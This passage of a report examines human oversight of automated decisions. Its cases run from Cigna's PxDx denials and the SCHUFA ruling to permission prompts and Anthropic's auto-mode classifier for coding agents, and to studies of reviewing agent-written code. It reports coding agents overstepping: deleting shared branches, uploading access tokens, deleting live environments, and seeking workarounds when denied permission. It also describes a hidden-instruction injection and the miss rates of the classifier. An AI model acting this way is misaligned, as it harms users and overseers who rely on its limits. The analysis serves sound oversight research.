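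The case is still undecided. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the timetable both sides proposed, they would argue about that request until March 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

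### SCHUFA: a score that decides

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. It sells these scores to banks, which formally decide whether to lend.

A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions and only supplied information to those who did.

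The dispute was over Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

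On a narrow reading, Article 22 would not have applied to either company. A bank employee made the decision, so it was not solely automated. SCHUFA's process was automated, but SCHUFA said it made no decision. The woman would also have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court avoided this gap by treating the calculation of the score as the decision. It held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court looked at how much the score determined the outcome, even though a bank employee was formally involved.

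The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. European data protection authorities had already warned against this in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The Court added a way to check that involvement from the outside, by looking at how closely outcomes follow the score.

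It did not say how closely they must do so. A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases surely draws strongly on it, while one that also weighs payslips and often reaches a different answer may not. National courts have to judge the cases in between. High agreement is also ambiguous, because a loan officer who examined every application independently might still agree with a very good score most of the time. A court would need to know how the officer reached the answer to tell whether the officer had relied on the score.

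### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 concerns whether a decision is automated. The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates how people oversee AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that set prices or assess risks for life and health insurance.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

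- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles divide the duty sensibly, since a bank cannot redesign software it has bought, and the company that sold it has no power to authorise the bank's employees to refuse the software's output.

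The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each person wrongly confirms one in five false matches. Both will confirm one in 25 if they judge independently, but one in five if the second simply follows the first. Under a large exception, EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where applying it would be disproportionate.

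These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, including credit scoring. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so a lender already has to consider whether its employees really make the decisions.

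The technical standards that would turn Article 14 into concrete steps are late too. Johann Laux, who researches the law of human oversight at Oxford, said in a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute that the missing standards were the reason for the planned delay. He added that the International Organization for Standardization was not close to finishing its own standard on human oversight.

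Articles 14 and 26 require competent overseers with suitable tools, but they also lack a measure of success, such as a share of errors that overseers must catch. The duty to make people aware of automation bias looks especially weak given the physicians who followed faulty advice despite 20 hours of AI training. A regulator could argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 demands evidence of results. Until standards or courts settle the point, however, a company could plausibly claim to comply by producing a training certificate and an organisation chart.

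PxDx is one of the clearest examples of human oversight failing, but these articles would probably not cover a European version of it. The Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so a patient would have to rely on its Article 22 and argue, as in the SCHUFA case, that the list had in effect already determined the decision.

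### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules of this kind are mistaken in principle. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require such oversight and made two objections.

His first is that people cannot do what the policies require of them. Some policies restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, which an agency can satisfy by adding someone who approves everything. Others stress that officials may override the algorithm, but the research Green reviews finds that people are poor at choosing when to do so, following bad advice and rejecting good advice. A third group requires "meaningful" human involvement, supported by explanations or training, but neither has reliably made people better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes.

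Green's second objection is that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes matters worse, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to reject. Officials can admit that a system makes serious errors but say that a person will catch them. When the person misses them, a front-line employee gets the blame, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Green's study does not cover private companies such as Cigna, but Cigna's history fits his second objection. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the legal department approved it. Cigna could cite the doctors' signatures as evidence that a doctor had reviewed the claims, and it did so in court.

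Research on public trust supports the same conclusion. Laux said on the podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, but that this trust is misplaced if the person is not effective. An organisation can therefore gain trust by adding a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer catches any errors.

Green proposes to shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show with empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could proceed only after a democratic process approved it. The agency could not defend the system by pointing to its human reviewers unless it had shown that they catch the algorithm's errors.

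### Whether the duty can be made effective

Laux agrees with much of the diagnosis. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he accepts that overseers are often unreliable, because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and he criticises the AI Act for giving little guidance on making oversight effective. But he does not conclude that lawmakers should drop the duty. Democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by limiting terms of office, requiring joint decisions, requiring reasons and allowing appeals. Laux argues that AI oversight can use similar devices, so that it does not depend on one person being attentive and impartial.

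On the podcast, Laux applied the same thinking to instructions. A company can give its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then tick a box saying it has instructed them. Laux would test afterwards whether the overseer uses the instructions as intended. He also rejected a single standard for everyone, because a specialist doctor has years of training to draw on when judging an AI's recommendation, while someone using a chatbot at work may have none.

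The evidence from medicine favours Laux's view that oversight can work. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight are demanding, but radiologists in the MASAI trial apparently met them. Green's claim is therefore too strong if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well. But the trial also supports his remedy, because the researchers had to compare the arrangement with ordinary practice to know that it worked.

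Green and Laux therefore disagree mainly about what should happen when nobody has tested the oversight. Green would keep the system out of use. The AI Act will let a company deploy a high-risk system if, among other things, it has designed the oversight properly and assigned suitable people. Laux would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy before anyone relies on it, but he concedes that this is slow and expensive, and that checklists are cheaper and easier to apply widely.

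A good objection to Green's position is that officials who decide without an algorithm also make mistakes, and agencies have rarely had to prove that those officials are accurate. Keeping out a useful system because its oversight is unproven could leave people with worse decisions. This objection is strongest where decisions are rare and a test would take years. It is much weaker for a lender or an insurer with thousands of similar cases a month, which could test its reviewers on a few hundred old cases with known answers. For decisions like these, Green's demand for proof beforehand seems reasonable and not very burdensome.

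### Telling a decision from a signature

An organisation can find out whether its own reviewers decide anything without settling that debate. Four things are worth examining, starting with the time reviewers spend on each case.

Time is the easiest to measure. The organisation can have competent people judge a sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation, then compare their times with its reviewers' times. It should do this separately for each kind of case, because confirming that a claim lacks a billing code takes seconds, while deciding whether a patient needed a test takes longer. A very short time can rule out a real decision, as 1.2 seconds does when the case requires reading a medical record, but a long time is weak evidence of one because the reviewer may have left the case open while doing something else.

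A reviewer who sees only what the software used can check whether it followed its rules, but not whether the rules suit the case. Van Terheyden's symptoms, for example, were not in his diagnosis code, and a bank employee who receives only a credit score cannot see whether the agency has confused two people with the same name. To check whether reviewers see enough, the organisation can take past decisions that turned out to be wrong and ask an expert to find the mistakes using only the reviewer's screen. If the expert cannot find them, more time or training will not help the reviewer.

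Power to overturn is harder to assess because it depends on what happens to people who use it. One example is naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, whose software predicts how long a patient will need rehabilitation. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. These employees may be allowed to disagree with the software, but they have a strong reason not to. Cigna put milder pressure on its medical directors, with monthly scorecards that showed how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

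Sterz and colleagues warned that paperwork can have the same effect when reviewers must file a report after every override. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that reviewers justify their decisions in their own words, which makes it harder to approve something unread. An organisation that adopts this should require the justification for a random sample of cases, whichever way the reviewer decided.

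That leaves the overturn rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer reverses. It is tempting to treat a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping and a high one as proof of independence. An invented example shows why neither follows. Three reviewers each receive 1,000 recommended denials:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials among the 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 200 |
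| Denials overturned | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Overturn rate | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Wrong denials among those overturned | 9 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong denials that still take effect | 1 | 190 | 160 |
| Sound denials overturned by mistake | 1 | 0 | 160 |

Reviewers A and B have the same overturn rate, but A catches nearly every wrong denial and B misses almost all of them. C looks the most independent but could have done equally well by picking 200 cases at random, because a fifth of the denials C overturned were wrong, the same share as among all the denials. The overturn rate is informative only alongside the number of wrong recommendations and the share of them that the reviewer caught.

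HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that private Medicare plans in the United States denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and the plans overturned more than 80% of those, or about 10% of all denials. These figures don't establish what share of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The share could range from roughly 10%, if every denial that nobody appealed was sound, to about 98%, if none of them was. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, because patients may send new information with the appeal.

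To measure a reviewer's quality, the organisation has to check cases that nobody has complained about. It can give independent experts a random sample of both accepted and overturned recommendations, showing them the full file but not the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. This also shows whether a change in the overturn rate is an improvement. The rate may fall because the software has improved or because reviewers have stopped looking, and rise because reviewers have become more careful or because an update has made the software worse. Setting reviewers a target for the rate would make it much less informative, since they could meet the target by overturning a few cases at random.

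## Approving an agent's actions one by one: permission prompts in coding tools

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who signed denials in batches, programmers who use an AI coding agent approve its actions one at a time, sometimes hundreds of times a day.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools on a programmer's computer. The user describes a task, such as fixing a failing test, and the model responds with a request to read a file, change one or run a command. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is complete. A command is a line of text that the computer executes. It can list the files in a folder, but it can also delete them, send them to an outside server or change a database that customers are using.

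A permission prompt interrupts this cycle before a request takes effect, showing the user the command or file change and asking whether to allow it. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code originally asked before every file change and command. The user is therefore a human in the loop, acting as an approver.

Anthropic keeps a log of mistakes its agents have made inside the company. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. No attacker was involved. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, attributes all three to a model that took more initiative than the user intended.

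The user who has to stop an agent's harmful actions also wants the task finished. Approving an action takes one click, while refusing it delays the work. Nobody sees the harm that a refusal prevented, and that harm might have fallen on colleagues or customers instead of the user. Baum and Laux warned against giving both jobs to one person. Combining them makes sense here because the user knows best what they asked for, but it weakens the check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

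### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many mostly harmless requests.

The approval rate alone cannot show this, for the same reason that a low overturn rate does not prove rubber-stamping. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect approver would accept nearly all of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive or that the agent started making better requests.

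Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This shows that users don't accept everything the tool proposes. But users may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the gap doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that the prompts wear them down. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

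*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (a few had both problems). Incident reports leave out the times when a prompt prevented damage, so they can't show how often prompts work.

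### Testing the approvers

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, researchers have to mix known ones in with harmless ones. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew only that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not which behaviour was being measured.

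Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because the underlying command was unchanged. Anthropic then gave the same dangerous commands to its classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block an action.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
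|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. If testers had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the number caught would have risen only from 937 to 943.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fall resembles the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's watch-keeping experiment, but it may partly reflect that people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Most testers were either not reading the prompts from the start or not recognising the danger in what they read.

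Anthropic did not report how many harmless requests the testers rejected, so the test gives their hit rate but not their false-alarm rate. The classifier's false-alarm figure comes from March, when an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions.

Test conditions could have biased the testers' result in either direction. The testers had no data of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a company's database. But they knew they were being evaluated, and real dangerous commands are often less obvious than the planted ones.

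People can do better when judging requests is their only task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 agent actions. With a conventional prompt, they rejected 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the share Anthropic's testers caught. The volunteers had no coding task to finish, and half of the requests were unsafe, which gave them good reason to look closely. The requests and the participants also differed between the two tests, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered most.

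Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who returns to approving each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will look more dangerous because they involve riskier work.

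### Screening by default

Anthropic introduced the classifier in March 2026 as "auto mode", an option for some customers, and opened it to all users in July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to choose it. By November, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, recent versions started ordinary interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Claude Code's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

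In auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project usually needs no review, because the user can undo a bad edit with version control. Most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's request and the action the agent is attempting, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence it.

The March version ran a quick first check, then a slower second check on anything it had flagged. Anthropic tested it on the employees' 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

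| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both judgements | 0.4% | 17% |

The second judgement removed most of the needless interruptions but let through more of the actions that should have been blocked. The miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The limits of the user's agreement were unclear, and settling them was as hard for software as settling unclear boundaries was for people in the earlier cases.

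If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users and organisations can also require a prompt for particular actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

The user has therefore moved from being in the loop for almost every action to being mostly on the loop. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, that action can take effect with nobody watching.

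Anthropic benefits commercially from this change because an agent that stops less often is easier to sell. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Outside firms have also tested the classifier. In a pilot with Anthropic, the AI safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But the outside tests did not compare the classifier with people, so the claim that it outperforms them rests on Anthropic's own studies.

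The gap between 13.6% and 89% is still too large to dismiss just because a vendor paid for the test. It supports the conclusion that the classifier catches more of the obvious dangers than people who are clicking through prompts while doing something else, but it does not show that the classifier beats a careful reviewer. In March Anthropic itself wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

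### Named accountability and limited permissions

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, came to a similar view of repeated approval without relying on Anthropic's data. In June 2026 he told The Register, a technology news site, that a human in the loop is not necessarily the gold standard. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* explains his argument.

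Brandwine's first point is that people become less careful with repetition. He expects someone who approves an agent's actions to do a good job at first and then an acceptable one, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He gives the example of emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day, respond less after weeks of false alarms, and eventually miss a real emergency. He calls this "normalization of deviance", in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal.

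He also says that an agent asked to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it, although nobody has given it malicious instructions. If it then learns only that it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to get the same result. Amazon got much better results by also giving the agent the reason, for example that deletion would disrupt a live service. A reviewer who can only click "no" cannot give a reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise reports agents that did more than users had asked without breaking any permission rule.

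Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end" instead of repeated approval. Whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, including an outage caused by a script that the agent wrote and ran. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the activity log shows when an agent, rather than the employee it was working for, took an action. He wants this to make employees think about how they deploy agents without making them afraid to deploy them.

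Amazon combines accountability with three layers of permissions. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of privileges, and narrower permissions depend on the task and what the user wants. Brandwine concedes that none of this is foolproof. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, wrote in November that an agent should have at most the permissions of the employee it works for, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and to keep records of what the agents do. Amazon has a commercial interest in such controls because it sells tools for restricting and recording agents' actions.

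Holding people accountable afterwards does not restore a deleted database. Accountability can prevent harm only by making people more careful beforehand, and that requires them to foresee what the agent might do. Uber's operators knew they could lose their jobs for using a phone, and some used one anyway. Someone who deploys an agent has even less control over the harmful act, because the agent chooses it. Brandwine himself points out that agents do not fear losing a job or going to jail.

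Amazon's experience supports the objection. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts how the company's in-house coding tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business* reports that Amazon described its problems with the tool as a matter of "user access control". By that account, the tool could do the damage because someone had overly broad access. Naming a responsible person would not have prevented the outage, but a permission rule that blocked deletion might have.

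Limited permissions are therefore the stronger half of Brandwine's proposal, because they stop an action before it happens and do not depend on anyone's attention. Accountability helps mainly by giving someone a reason to keep permissions narrow when employees ask for more access, as he says they do. But limited permissions cannot prevent all damage, because some jobs require access that could cause it. An agent that maintains a database, for example, may sometimes have to delete part of it.

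Amazon has not given up human approval either. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported in March 2026 that, after a series of outages in its online shop, the company began to require a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon said only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The sign-off rule conflicts with Brandwine's view less than it seems to, because he objects to approving one small action after another. Under the rule, a senior engineer reviews a finished change and does not depend on its quick approval.

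### Which actions still merit a prompt

A permission prompt is worth keeping if it is rare, the action could do serious damage, and the approver can understand what the action will do.

Screening an agent's actions before asking for approval reduces the number of prompts, which gives people more time for each decision, and makes a larger share of the prompts worth refusing. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. A classifier that blocks 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones would stop about 9 dangerous and 40 harmless actions. If a person reviewed only those 49, nearly one in five would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 without screening. The classifier would still miss about one dangerous action, which would run without review.

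A reviewer could also make things worse by approving most of the actions the classifier flags. Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that it blocked. People might be more careful if they saw only flagged actions with a reason attached, but Anthropic's test did not examine that. Until someone tests it, a flagged action should stay blocked unless the reviewer can explain why it is safe.

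The damage an action can do depends on how far its effects reach and whether anyone can undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions on these two measures, so that software always blocks the worst, always allows the harmless and sends the rest to a person. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that takes a similar approach. At its middle setting, an agent can edit files in the user's project folders freely, but it must ask before changing files elsewhere or submitting a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

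The approver also has to understand the action, and many prompts make that hard. Most coding tools in use show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A short command that runs a script looks routine, but approving it allows everything the script does.

A prompt can also describe one step clearly without revealing the harm. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a report, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the prompt reveals the problem. Huang makes the same point about a record of 47 approvals, which doesn't show their combined effect.

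Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt, with 20 people using each.

| What the prompt showed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

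Participants approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave more information. It is unclear whether arranging that information around the consequence also helped, because the adjusted difference between the last two prompts ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and the participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media.

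The better prompts are also impractical for a tool that asks before every command, though they may be acceptable for a few decisions a day. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, and the reviewer would wrongly refuse about 14% of harmless requests.

Applied to common actions, the three conditions give different answers:

| Action | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|
| Editing a file in the project | No prompt, because version control can undo it |
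| Running a script the agent has just written | Automatic screening and an isolated environment, because the command does not show what the script will do |
| Deleting live data the task does not involve | A permission rule that prohibits it |
| Deleting live data as part of the task | A prompt that names the data and says whether a backup exists |
| Sending a message or file to someone outside | A prompt that shows the recipient, the full content and where it came from |

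Some of Anthropic's customers have made similar exceptions. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. They can judge a message in a few seconds but can't take it back once a colleague has read it.

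For the most damaging actions, such as deleting live data, the approver should be someone other than the user, who wants the task finished. Involving a second person takes time, and that person knows less about the task, so the prompt has to show them the user's original instruction as well as the action. This is practical for an organisation if such requests come up only a few times a month.

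## Reviewing code an agent has written: confidence without detection

Reviewing an agent's finished code is a bigger job than answering a permission prompt, because a prompt shows one action and a single change can run to hundreds of lines. Programmers usually submit such a change as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague reads before it joins the shared program. Automatic tests also run on it, but they catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. The reviewer has to find the silent defects, which pass the available tests and give no visible sign.

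### Looking for faults in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how often people find silent defects. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks, such as building a class roster or a waiting list. An agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of built-in checks before they could hand it over. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

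The researchers controlled the agent's first version of the code. In two of the six tasks it was correct, in two it failed the checks and included a comment explaining the problem, and in two it contained a silent defect. Participants did one task of each kind, saw their scores, and then did the other three.

| | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|
| First round | 27.8% (10 of 36) |
| Second round | 51.4% (18 of 35) |
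| Beginners, by their own rating (6 people) | 16.7% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39.1% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57.1% |

Skill in Python seems to have helped, but the least and most skilled groups were tiny. The beginners resolved two of 12 defects, so one more success would have raised their rate by eight percentage points. People who often delegated long tasks to an AI agent were no better at finding its mistakes, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a small advantage.

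The participants were 19 to 35 years old, with an average age of 25, about the age of graduate students and junior engineers. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how many of them programmed for a living, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often senior engineers miss faults. Professional reviewers may miss fewer because they know their own program and have more to lose. One participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. But professionals also look for rarer faults in much larger changes, which could make them miss more.

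### Tests that could not expose the fault

In the billing task, the agent had to add up what each member of a club owed. The code should subtract refunds from the total and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version ignored both. Some invented amounts show what a reviewer would see when testing it:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Charges of $30 and $20 | $50 | $50 |
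| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

A reviewer who ran the first two tests would get two correct answers and might feel thorough, especially since the second covers a special case. But neither test could have exposed the fault, because the code handles ordinary and cancelled charges correctly. To find it, the reviewer has to test a refund or notice that the line dealing with refunds does nothing.

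Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in every task with a silent defect. Their counts show where the 43 unresolved ones went wrong:

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault without recognising it | 5 |
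| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of these 43 failures, the participant did more than the study required, but in 28 of those they never produced evidence that could have revealed the fault. Telling them to check more carefully might only have led them to run more tests of the same kind.

The reviewers did not know which evidence would reveal an error. A useful test gives different results for correct and incorrect code, so the reviewer has to imagine how the code might be wrong before choosing the test. This takes some knowledge of programming and of what the program is for. Someone who has worked in accounts would probably think of refunds sooner than a better programmer who has not. Practice in delegating work to agents teaches neither kind of knowledge, which may be why it did not help.

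In a task about merging duplicate tags, the supplied example did not test whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike, so one participant tested this and found the fault. Others asked the agent to handle "edge cases" or to write the tests. That can work, but the reviewer still has to know what the agent's tests leave out. For example, an agent that has confused refunds with cancellations may write a test that repeats the mistake.

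The overall success rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. In the easiest task, billing, nine of 12 participants resolved the defect. Only one of 12 did so in the hardest task, where the code was supposed to combine overlapping classes in the same room but also combined back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00.

### Why confidence is no guide

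Participants rated their confidence in each solution from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 to 34 of the 43 solutions (79%) in which a silent defect remained. In the first round, average confidence was 4.1 when they had missed or failed to fix the defect and 4.3 when they had resolved it, so a manager will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have helped the people who missed the defect. Participants also rated their checking as more thorough when they had found a fault, but finding one may itself make people feel thorough.

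The second round was more encouraging. About 92% of participants made extra checks in each round, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, apparently because their checks were better targeted. Seeing the first round's results may have taught them what to look for, and one participant concluded that the tasks might contain traps. But participants had also had more practice, and without a comparison group that didn't see the results, the study can't separate the two explanations. If the feedback was responsible, an employer could get a similar benefit by placing known faults, called seeded errors, among real work and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

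The participants' confidence hardly changed between rounds. They became better at finding defects without becoming better at knowing when they had missed one.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure prompts people to check more closely, but that a single success may be enough to end this. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, compared with one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

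This fits the older research on complacency, but the second figure comes from only six people and is suspiciously low. Participants resolved about 40% of the silent defects they met before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure had made them more careful only temporarily, their rate should have returned to that level, not dropped to 9%. Either one correct result made people more trusting than they had been at the start, or those six people happened to do badly. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, and it is too weak a basis for deciding how often reviewers need a reminder.

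### Shortcuts among experienced developers

More experienced people take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 13 of them with at least seven years' programming experience. These developers restrict the agent beforehand, plan the work with it, watch it work and review the result. But some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, even though a silent defect passes the tests by definition.

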